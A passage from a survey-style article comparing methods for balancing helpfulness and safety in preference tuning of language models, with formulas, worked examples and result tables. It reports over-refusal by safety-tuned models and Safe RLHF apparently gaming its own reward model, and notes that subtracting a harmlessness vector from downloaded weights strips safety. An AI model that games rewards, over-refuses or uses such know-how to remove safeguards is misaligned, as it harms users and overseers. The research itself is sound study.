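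where $\rho_\theta$ is again an answer's log-ratio and $y_w$ is the more helpful answer. The second difference, divided by $w$ along with the rest, acts as a margin. If the more helpful answer is also safer, its log-ratio has to rise further to achieve the same loss. If it is less safe, a smaller rise is enough.

Suppose that a harmful answer is preferred to a refusal for helpfulness but scores 4 points lower on safety. With equal weights, the expression inside $\sigma$ starts at 4 instead of 0. Training still pushes the model towards the harmful answer, but initially about 7% as strongly as ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$.

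A pair in which labellers preferred the harmful answer can therefore never teach the model to prefer the refusal. The model has to learn that from other pairs, in which labellers preferred a safer answer and the margin strengthens the push towards it. With enough varied labels, these pushes balance at the weighted sum of the two rewards. If the harmful answer's helpfulness reward is 2 higher than the refusal's and its safety reward is 4 lower, equal weights of 0.5 give a total difference of −1, so the model learns to prefer the refusal.

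Zhou and colleagues proved that, in theory, MODPO has the same best solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. In tests on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, it balanced the two at least as well as reinforcement learning did, using about a third of the computation. MODPO still requires a separate training run for each choice of weights.

### BFPO's single ranking

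*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combined the helpfulness and safety signals into one ranking. Safe, helpful answers come first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones. Unsafe answers come last and rank lower the more helpful they are.

Let $y_+$ be the more helpful answer in a pair and $y_-$ the less helpful one, and let $I$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

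$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho_\theta(x,y_+)-\rho_\theta(x,y_-)-\frac{\tfrac32 I(y_+)-\tfrac12 I(y_-)-a}{\tau}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $a$ shifts the targets and $\tau$ sets their scale. The fraction is a target for the gap between the two log-ratios. With $a=0.5$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, its numerator is 0.5 when both answers are safe and −1 when only the more helpful one is unsafe. A negative target teaches the model to favour the less helpful answer, which MODPO's margin can't do on a single pair.

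Zhang and colleagues first tried to improve an existing chat model, Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers had tuned with DPO on helpfulness data. Zhang's team had the model answer 9,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and kept about 1,500 that produced harmful answers. An automatic classifier labeled the answers for safety, and another model ranked them for helpfulness.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Recognising harm | Harmless answers | Average harmlessness |
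|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 10.99% | 59.05% | 62.94% | 60.99% |
| After DPO | 13.07% | 59.28% | 74.39% | 66.83% |
| After BFPO | 14.41% | 59.02% | 88.79% | 73.90% |

BFPO raised average harmlessness from 60.99% to 73.90%. All of this gain came from the model's own answers, since its ability to recognise bias, toxicity and unethical acts barely changed. The classifier that labelled the training data also judged those answers, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier labels as harmful. The DPO run had the same advantage but improved less.

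In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on example answers, then trained it on 30,000 preference pairs each from UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. With BFPO, the model gave harmless answers 95.24% of the time, compared with 39.71% for ordinary DPO on a simple mixture of the same datasets. The DPO model scored lower than Zephyr, which is also based on Mistral 7B and reached 62.94% despite having no safety data in its DPO stage.

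So adding safety pairs doesn't reliably make DPO safer, although Zephyr's different supervised training may explain some of the gap. The study doesn't include a safety score for the supervised checkpoint, so we can't tell from it whether preference tuning on the DPO mixture lowered safety.

### SafeDPO's reordered pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, returned to the original limit on every answer. They showed that the best model under this rule has a simple form. It keeps the usual RLHF solution for safe answers and gives unsafe answers a probability of zero:

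$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}&\text{if }c(x,y)\le0,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This requires the reference model to give safe answers at least some probability for every prompt.

SafeDPO approximates this model by taking helpfulness preferences, swapping the answers if only the preferred one is unsafe and discarding the pair if both are. The loss is then

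$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\{\rho_\theta(x,\tilde y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,\tilde y_l)\}-(\tilde h_l-\tilde h_w)\,\Delta\Big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers after reordering. The labels $\tilde h_w$ and $\tilde h_l$ are 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so the margin $\Delta$ applies only when the pair contains one of each.

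Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network. The table gives worked examples for four invented pairs, with $\Delta=10$ as in the main experiments.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | SafeDPO prefers | Margin | Loss at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to ask for guest access (safe) | A bare refusal (safe) | Guest access | 0 | 0.69 |
| How to ask for guest access (safe) | "Try guessing the password" (unsafe) | Guest access | 10 | 10.00 |
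| Working steps to crack the password (unsafe) | A bare refusal (safe) | Refusal | 10 | 10.00 |
| Working steps to crack the password (unsafe) | "Try guessing the password" (unsafe) | Neither; pair discarded | – | – |

The margin keeps training focused on pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap between the log-ratios would have to reach 100 before such a pair's gradient weight fell to half its maximum. Ordinary DPO starts training with every pair at that half weight.

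Kim and colleagues proved that adding the margin doesn't change the best possible model, because that model already assigns zero probability to unsafe answers. Training stops well before reaching that model, so the margin can still affect the result. At $\Delta=50$, it made the model less helpful. The proof also doesn't rule out likelihood displacement during training.

### SafeDPO's results

For the main experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF answers and used it as the starting model for four DPO variants and Safe RLHF. The first three columns come from held-out prompts in the same dataset. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and helpfulness-only DPO scores 10. The last two come from XSTest, where GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

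| Training | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, reward model | XSTest, safe answers to unsafe prompts | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.0 | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness, preferred answer safe | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
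| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO roughly doubled the share of safe answers compared with the starting model. Removing pairs with an unsafe preferred answer produced little of this gain, so reversing preferences was much more effective than filtering them. The margin may also have contributed more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call its effect on the other DPO variants modest, but adding it to harmlessness-only DPO raised the share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%.

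SafeDPO's greater safety came with more over-refusal. On XSTest, it gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but fully or partly refused 23 more harmless requests. A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe answers. Safe RLHF's average cost on the held-out prompts was −3.63, which would meet a limit of −3, but 11% of its answers were unsafe.

SafeDPO took about 23 minutes to train on the researchers' hardware, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF, including training its reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues also applied SafeDPO to models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, and at least 95% of each model's answers were safe.

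Five human raters judged SafeDPO's helpfulness less favourably than GPT-4 did. They rated 94.3% of its answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 43% and 86.8% for the starting model. Safe RLHF's results were almost the same. The raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so they could count detailed harmful advice as helpful. GPT-4 usually gave such advice a low helpfulness score, which made the safer models look more helpful.

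### Adjusting the weights during training

Choosing a good fixed mixture of datasets can take many training runs. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, adjusted the mixture automatically by comparing the model with specialists. They first used DPO to train a separate specialist on each dataset. They then trained a general model to minimise

$$\max_i\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\big\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_i,z),\,0\big\},$$

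where $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss on example $z$, and $\theta$ and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the general model and of the specialist for dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$. Training gives more weight to the dataset on which the general model is furthest behind its specialist. Suppose the losses are 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.30 for safety, and the specialists reach 0.50 and 0.10. Safety gets more weight because it has more room to improve, even though its loss is lower.

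One version of AutoMixAlign changes each dataset's weight in the loss, and the other changes how often it samples from each dataset. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ToxiGen tests whether it produces hateful text. Higher scores are better.

| Training | ToxiGen | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
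| Supervised checkpoint | 51.60 | 8.64 | 35.30 | 31.85 |
| UltraFeedback specialist | 36.10 | 17.59 | 42.51 | 32.07 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF specialist | 100.00 | 6.66 | 29.02 | 45.23 |
| Both datasets, pooled | 99.99 | 6.90 | 41.22 | 49.37 |
| Both, sampled equally | 99.93 | 15.51 | 44.18 | 53.21 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing weights | 99.74 | 16.21 | 44.55 | 53.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing sampling | 99.99 | 16.88 | 44.55 | 53.81 |

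AutoMixAlign came close to both specialist models at once, but equal sampling did almost as well. Every mixture scored nearly 100 on ToxiGen, so the test couldn't distinguish between them on safety. Adaptive weighting helped more clearly when Corrado and colleagues trained on chat, coding and safety data together. The version that changes weights averaged 54.38, compared with 44.96 for equal sampling, mainly because equal sampling did badly on coding. On ToxiGen, the version that changes weights scored slightly lower than equal sampling, 95.91 compared with 99.99.

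Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), from Li, Zhang and colleagues, compares gradients instead of losses. It builds on an older algorithm that tries to improve every objective at once by combining their gradients with the weights that make the sum as short as possible. The resulting update improves all the objectives by the same amount, which can slow progress on an objective that still needs much more improvement.

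GAPO first divides each gradient by its length. Suppose the safety gradient is 4 units long, the helpfulness gradient is 1 unit, and the two are at right angles. For a very small step, the older algorithm improves both rewards equally, while GAPO improves the safety reward four times as much as the helpfulness reward. A second version divides by the squared length, which raises the ratio to 16. To save memory, Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated the weights from the gradients of the last layer only, so the guarantee of improvement doesn't strictly cover the whole network.

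GAPO and several other methods were applied to a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Mistral 7B, using PKU-SafeRLHF in one set of runs and HH-RLHF in another. The table shows the version of GAPO that divides by length.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | PKU-SafeRLHF, safe answers | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 2.33 | 69.24% | 5.75 | 75.17% |
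| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | 38.88% | 9.44 | 51.25% |
| PPO, safety only | −7.21 | 99.48% | −2.53 | 99.83% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.35% | 7.62 | 75.82% |
| Older gradient algorithm | 7.34 | 79.64% | 10.90 | 84.00% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 83.82% | 12.56 | 89.49% |

GAPO improved both helpfulness and safety relative to the starting model, though about one in six answers on PKU-SafeRLHF was still unsafe. On HH-RLHF, it also scored higher on helpfulness than the model trained for helpfulness alone. Training for helpfulness alone should produce a model at least as helpful, so that model may not have been trained as well as it could have been.

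Safe RLHF left safety almost unchanged in this comparison, whereas Dai and colleagues had used it to cut harmful answers to 2.45%. This may be because the method limits only the average cost. The supervised checkpoint's average harmlessness score on PKU-SafeRLHF was already positive, at 1.78. If that score is the cost with its sign reversed, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, the model met a cost limit of zero before training began, even though 31% of its answers were unsafe, and the multiplier would probably have risen little during training.

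### Helpfulness training without a safety signal

The single-goal models in these studies also provide some of the clearest evidence that preference tuning can make a model less safe. Kim and colleagues' helpfulness-only DPO lowered the share of safe answers from 45.5% to 37.6%, a loss of 63 safe answers on about 800 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's ratings also showed a drop of about ten percentage points. Both drops are relative to the model's supervised checkpoint, so they directly measure the effect of the preference stage.

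Li, Zhang and colleagues found larger drops in safety scores, of 30 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 24 on HH-RLHF. They used PPO, so a weakness specific to DPO's loss can't explain the result. Likelihood displacement may still worsen the drop in some DPO runs, but these experiments show that rewarding helpfulness alone can make a model substantially less safe even without that effect.

The effect on safety scores also depends on the helpfulness data. Corrado and colleagues' UltraFeedback specialist fell from 51.60 to 36.10 on ToxiGen, while specialists trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and on coding preferences rose to 69.77 and 76.31. ToxiGen measures hateful text, not help with dangerous requests, so a model could improve on it and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests fell after DPO on Chatbot Arena data.

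### How closely the tests match the original problem

Most of these safety gains come from training on PKU-SafeRLHF or closely related data, and several studies also test on it. Held-out prompts from the same dataset can show that a model generalizes beyond its training examples, but they share the dataset's style and definition of harm. BFPO's tests and XSTest provide some evidence from other data.

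The judges are also often related to the training signal. Kim and colleagues scored answers from Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with a reward model nearly identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF. On a scale of 0 to 10, Safe RLHF got 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. When they switched to the reward model from their main comparison, SafeDPO was slightly ahead. This suggests that Safe RLHF had learned to raise its scores from its own reward model in ways that didn't raise its scores from other judges.

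That second reward model isn't fully independent either, because Dai and colleagues trained it on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. The human ratings and the comparisons by GPT models are therefore more informative. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO's answer was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 58% of comparisons and more harmful in 36%.

The starting models also differ from those that prompted the original concern. Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint was already very safe, and preference tuning lowered its scores mainly on jailbreak tests. The Alpaca checkpoints in these studies gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, and the main safety scores don't measure resistance to jailbreak templates separately. A method that teaches an unsafe model to refuse openly harmful requests may therefore not preserve a safe model's resistance to jailbreaks.

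The results also conflict on whether safety needs a special objective or only a sufficient amount of safety data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model trained with DPO on a simple mixture of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF gave harmless answers only 39.71% of the time. Corrado and colleagues sampled equally from the same two datasets, and their model scored 99.93 on ToxiGen. The tests and starting checkpoints differed, so neither result shows how much of the improvement comes from keeping the signals separate.

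## Adjusting the balance after training

MODPO, BFPO and Safe RLHF fix the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train another model. Other methods allow the balance to be adjusted after training. They differ in what the developer stores and what changes when someone picks a new setting.

| Method | What the developer stores | What changes with the setting |
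|---|---|---|
| Preference tokens | One model | Target scores in the prompt |
| Weight merging | Two or more tuned models | Each model's share in an average of their weights |
| Preference vectors | A starting model and one set of weight differences per objective | The multiplier on each set of differences |

### Target scores in the prompt

With controllable preference optimisation (CPO), a prompt can state how helpful, honest or harmless the answer should be. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B to follow such targets in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on example answers, adding preference tokens to the prompts. These are short labels, such as "helpfulness 5", that give the answer's rating. They then applied DPO to pairs ranked by the score

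$$R=\sum_i\omega_i\,g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i|&\text{if the prompt sets a target }c_i,\\p_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's rating on objective $i$, $\omega_i$ is the weight of that objective, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for missing a target. Suppose two answers have helpfulness ratings of 5 and 3 and are otherwise equal. The first ranks higher when the prompt sets a target of 5, and the second ranks higher when the target is 3, so the model can get both cases right only by using the label.

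GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 10. The harmlessness test used 200 jailbreak prompts from a public prompt-hacking competition.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

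Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for CPO, compared with 6.38 for DPO, but they took each score in the CPO average from a different setting. No single setting averages more than 6.71, and the harmlessness setting averages 5.92. The honesty setting, however, scored higher than DPO on all three measures.

Developers can also adjust a prompt without training the model to read labels. *The Safety Operator* (2026) optimises the safety instruction using a loss in which one parameter sets the trade-off between successful attacks and over-refusal.

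### Averaging the weights of tuned models

A label in the prompt asks the same model for a different kind of answer, whereas weight merging produces a different model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model per reward from a shared starting point, then averaged their weights:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights of the model trained on reward $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that model's share. Choosing new shares requires no further training.

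Averaging two neural networks doesn't generally give a working network. It can work here because the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. Rame and colleagues state the condition they need as

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ge\sum_i\lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

for every reward $R_k$. Suppose a helpful model scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and a cautious model scores 4 and 8. An equal merge then has to score at least 7 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. The condition held in their experiments with LLaMA-7B, but the rewards in those experiments measured the quality of summaries, reviews and answers, not refusal of harmful requests.

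Merging has also been part of a method designed for safety. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (SACPO), tuned a model for helpfulness first and safety second. Their justification follows from the known solution to the RLHF objective. With a helpfulness reward $r$ and a safety reward $g$ of weight $\lambda$, the best model satisfies

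$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)\}/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best model for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore use the helpful model as the reference for a second round of DPO on safety labels, with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

The right value of $\lambda$ is hard to find, because every attempt needs another training run and a noisy evaluation. The merged version of SACPO avoids the search by deliberately making the second model too cautious and then moving part of the way back:

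$$\theta_q=(1-q)\,\theta_{\text{helpful}}+q\,\theta_{\text{cautious}}.$$

Wachi and colleagues tried $q$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a version of Alpaca-7B. They used GPT-4 to compare the merged models with the supervised checkpoint on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. The merged models balanced helpfulness and safety better than simple averages of a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model. Tuning the cautious model from the helpful one may therefore help, though 83 prompts are too few to measure small differences in safety.

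### Scaling and adding preference vectors

Averages with positive shares stay between the models that a developer has trained. Preference vectors don't have this limit. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four DPO models from one supervised checkpoint. Two learned from the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other two learned from the same labels reversed. Subtracting the weights of each reversed model gives a vector for each objective:

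$$\phi_{\text{help}}=\theta_{\text{help}+}-\theta_{\text{help}-},\qquad \phi_{\text{harmless}}=\theta_{\text{harmless}+}-\theta_{\text{harmless}-}.$$

The final model is

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}}+\eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the supervised checkpoint, despite its name, and each $\eta$ is an adjustable multiplier. Changing a multiplier takes seconds. The following invented example uses a model with only two weights.

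| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Helpfulness vector | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harmlessness vector | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Result with multipliers 1 and 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Result with harmlessness at 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Result with harmlessness at 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Result with harmlessness at −1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Liang and colleagues set both multipliers to 1 and compared the method with several fixed-balance methods and a rewarded soup with equal weights. One fixed-balance method was a safety-first version of DPO, which prefers the more helpful answer when both are safe and the less harmful one otherwise. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and scored responses to 817 harmless questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

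| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Needless refusal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.065 | 1 hour |
| Safety-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.067 | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.101 | 4 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.212 | 19 hours |
| Rewarded soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.189 | 31 hours |

Preference vectors scored higher than BFPO and safety-first DPO on both ratings, but led to slightly more needless refusals. Human raters also preferred them to BFPO on both qualities. However, Liang and colleagues rewrote BFPO's squared loss as a DPO loss for this comparison, so the result may not apply to the original method.

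Some of the apparent benefit of the reversed labels may also come from the greater length of the full vectors. Vectors made only from the normally trained models gave a harmlessness score of 1.27 on a separate reward-model scale, compared with 3.25 for the full vectors, but the full vectors also change the weights more. Normal and reversed training moved the weights in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.7 (−1 means exactly opposite). If both changes were equally large, subtracting one from the other would give a vector about 1.8 times as long as either. Scaling up the simpler vectors by that factor would show how much of the gain came from length.

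### Hypervolume

An adjustable method produces a set of trade-offs instead of one result. Researchers usually score such a set by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that are better than a chosen reference point on every objective and that at least one setting matches or beats.

Suppose one setting scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the first covers a rectangle of area 3 and the second a rectangle of area 2. They overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is $3+2-1=4$.

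A single model that scored 2 on both objectives would also have a hypervolume of 4, although it would offer no choice of balance. Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which result. If someone swapped the labels, so that asking for safety gave the permissive model, the hypervolume would still be 4.

Another measure, the mean inner product, can detect swapped labels. It multiplies each objective's score by its requested weight, adds the results, and averages these sums over the settings. In the example, asking only for helpfulness should give 3 and asking only for safety should give 2, for an average of 2.5. With the labels swapped, both requests give 1, so the average falls to 1.

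Hypervolumes from different papers are rarely comparable, because they depend on the reference point and the reward scale. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between their models and an ideal point, so lower is better. By that measure, rewarded soups did slightly worse than training a separate model for each weighting on news summaries (0.367 compared with 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit summaries (1.176 compared with 1.186).

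### MI-EPO

In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (MI-EPO, July 2026), Xie, Ban and colleagues examined a problem with putting weights in the prompt. With MO-ODPO, an earlier method of this kind, the scores of answers written under different weights overlapped heavily, so a user could change the weights and get much the same answer.

Both methods generate two answers under randomly chosen weights, have a separate reward model rank them on each objective, and add up the resulting DPO losses using those weights. MI-EPO adds a term for each answer $y$:

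$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma\Big(\beta_w\big\{\rho_\theta(y\mid x,w^+)-\rho_\theta(y\mid x,w^-)\big\}\Big).$$

The weights $w^+$ produced the answer, $w^-$ is another random set, and $\rho_\theta$ is the answer's log-ratio when the prompt contains the given weights. Training adjusts only the second log-ratio, making the answer less likely under the wrong weights, $w^-$.

Xie and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B on 2,000 held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column shows how much scores varied under the same weights, so lower is better.

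| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Spread within a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

MI-EPO reduces to MO-ODPO when $\beta_w=0$, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the extra term well. On HH-RLHF, with Qwen3-8B, the gain was smaller, with hypervolume rising from 1.68 to 1.98 and the mean inner product from 0.64 to 0.68. Reward models produced all these scores, and the paper lists only one for each objective. The same models probably produced the training rankings, in which case the results may partly reflect what those models reward.

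### How predictably the settings work

Guo and colleagues tested each target separately. They also tested a model that went through the same supervised training with labels and then ordinary DPO.

| Quality measured | Training | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | CPO | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |
| Helpfulness | Ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
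| Honesty | CPO | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |
| Harmlessness | CPO | 1.56 | – | – | – | 7.64 |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary DPO | 7.5 | – | – | – | 7.2 |

The labels had almost no effect with ordinary DPO, but they worked with CPO, though unevenly. Helpfulness rose by more than 3 points between targets 2 and 3 but barely changed between 4 and 5. Honesty fell between targets 2 and 3. Harmlessness had only two settings, so the test can't show whether intermediate levels of safety are possible.

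Preference vectors gave smoother control. When Liang and colleagues varied both multipliers from −1 to 1, the reward models' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness changed gradually in the intended directions. Scores peaked at multipliers of around 1, so larger values don't keep improving the model.

However, the settings affect each other. In CPO, the helpfulness score was 4.09 with the harmlessness target raised to 5, and 7.11 with a helpfulness target of 5. The conflict is milder with preference vectors, whose helpfulness and harmlessness directions partly align (cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40).

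Adding other objectives can still weaken safety. With Llama 3.2 3B, the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors together raised the harmlessness score from −2.27 for the supervised checkpoint to 3.59. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and psychological support without changing the harmlessness multiplier, the score fell to 2.67.

The training algorithm also affects the results. Vectors made from PPO models instead of DPO models raised the 8B model's harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, but its refusal score on harmless questions rose from 0.10 to 0.70. A harmlessness setting can therefore work mainly by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

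### Control on unfamiliar red-teaming prompts

MI-EPO's test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so they don't test whether its control extends to new kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues took two-thirds of their 900 harmlessness prompts from other datasets, but their main scores pool all three sources, which could hide a drop on the unfamiliar prompts.

CPO's test is more informative, because the competition that supplied its jailbreaks wasn't among the listed sources of its training data. Raising the harmlessness label still increased the score from 1.56 to 7.64. But even at the higher setting, the model scored only 5.54 on the hardest group of prompts.

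The broadest test so far involves a related method that uses no preference pairs. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used about 18,000 synthetic conversations and stories to train a small add-on to a model's weights. The conversations and stories showed an AI following the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained a second add-on with similar documents about careful work, which contained no material on values, and subtracted it from the first. As with preference vectors, a multiplier sets how much of the difference to add to the model.

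The training documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, but at the default strength, the add-on raised the share of multi-turn attacks that Qwen3.5-4B resisted by about 30 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests also rose by 10 to 18 points, and performance on coding and tool use fell. Changing the strength multiplier produced a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

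The add-on trained only on careful work made the model easier to jailbreak. This is further evidence that training on harmless material can weaken existing safety behaviour.

### Who should set the safety weight

Rame and colleagues argue for choosing the balance after training because people disagree about what they want from a model, and a balance fixed in advance reflects the preferences of the engineers and researchers who chose it. Choosing afterwards makes the trade-off visible and lets different users have different models. Liang and colleagues likewise present user control as an advantage of preference vectors.

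The argument is strongest for qualities such as length or tone, where a bad choice mostly affects the user. It is weaker for safety, because harmful help can injure someone else. A user who gives safety no weight in a rewarded soup gets the helpfulness-only model, and Kim and colleagues' helpfulness-only DPO model was less safe than its supervised checkpoint. With preference vectors, a negative multiplier would push the model towards the answers that labellers judged more harmful.

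With CPO, a low harmlessness target in the prompt can push a preference-tuned model's safety score far below its starting model's. At the lowest target, the model scored 1.56 on jailbreaks, compared with 5.1 for the label-trained supervised checkpoint it started from.

Guo and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this control, and leave developers to decide whether to offer full access. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could also make models less safe. Lowet and Kurzeja give the control to the company running the model. The company could raise the safety setting for a user who repeatedly attempts jailbreaks and leave it lower for everyone else.

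A developer can respond to the worry about user control by setting a minimum level of harmlessness and allowing adjustments only above it. For example, a company using preference vectors could accept only harmlessness multipliers from 1 to 1.5. A tutoring service for children could then choose extra caution, but no customer could turn safety off. With preference tokens, the company would have to insert the harmlessness label itself and prevent users from adding a conflicting one.

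This works only while the company controls the model, because anyone who can download the weights and the harmlessness vector can subtract the vector from the weights.

A minimum setting also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, since Liang and colleagues' harmlessness score fell when they added other vectors. The developer would need to measure the unsafe rate, including on jailbreaks, across the combinations users can choose. Three objectives with five settings each already give 125 combinations. The developer would still decide how much harm is acceptable, so a minimum gives users only part of the choice Rame and colleagues want them to have.

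## Safety feedback that says more than which answer is better

A preference label records only which of two answers is better, no matter how much weight a developer gives to safety. It doesn't show why an answer is unsafe, how serious the harm is, or whether a safe and useful answer was possible.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get into her ex-husband's email account. The table compares three invented answers.

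| | Harmful answer | Bare refusal | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Working steps for taking over the account | "I can't help with that." | "Your lawyer can ask the court to order him to hand over the emails." |
| Preference label for the first two | Worse | Better | Not in the pair |
| Reason | Helps with a break-in | Safe, but offers no help | Safe, and offers a legal route |
| Severity of harm | Serious | None | None |

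The label teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. The label would be the same if the harm were trivial, or if both answers were refusals and one was more polite. A second pair could rank an answer that gives the legal route above the bare refusal, but only if someone had written that answer.

### A safety classifier and a penalty for refusing

A developer could instead have a classifier score each answer for safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) applies this method to Qwen3-4B, a finished chat model that can answer directly or reason first. The classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and detects refusals.

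Their first reward was 1 if the classifier rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Their second, a hybrid reward, added a quality score $q(x,y)$ from a separate helpfulness model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min\{-10,\;q(x,y)\}&\text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe,}\\\min\{-5,\;q(x,y)\}&\text{if the answer is a refusal,}\\q(x,y)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

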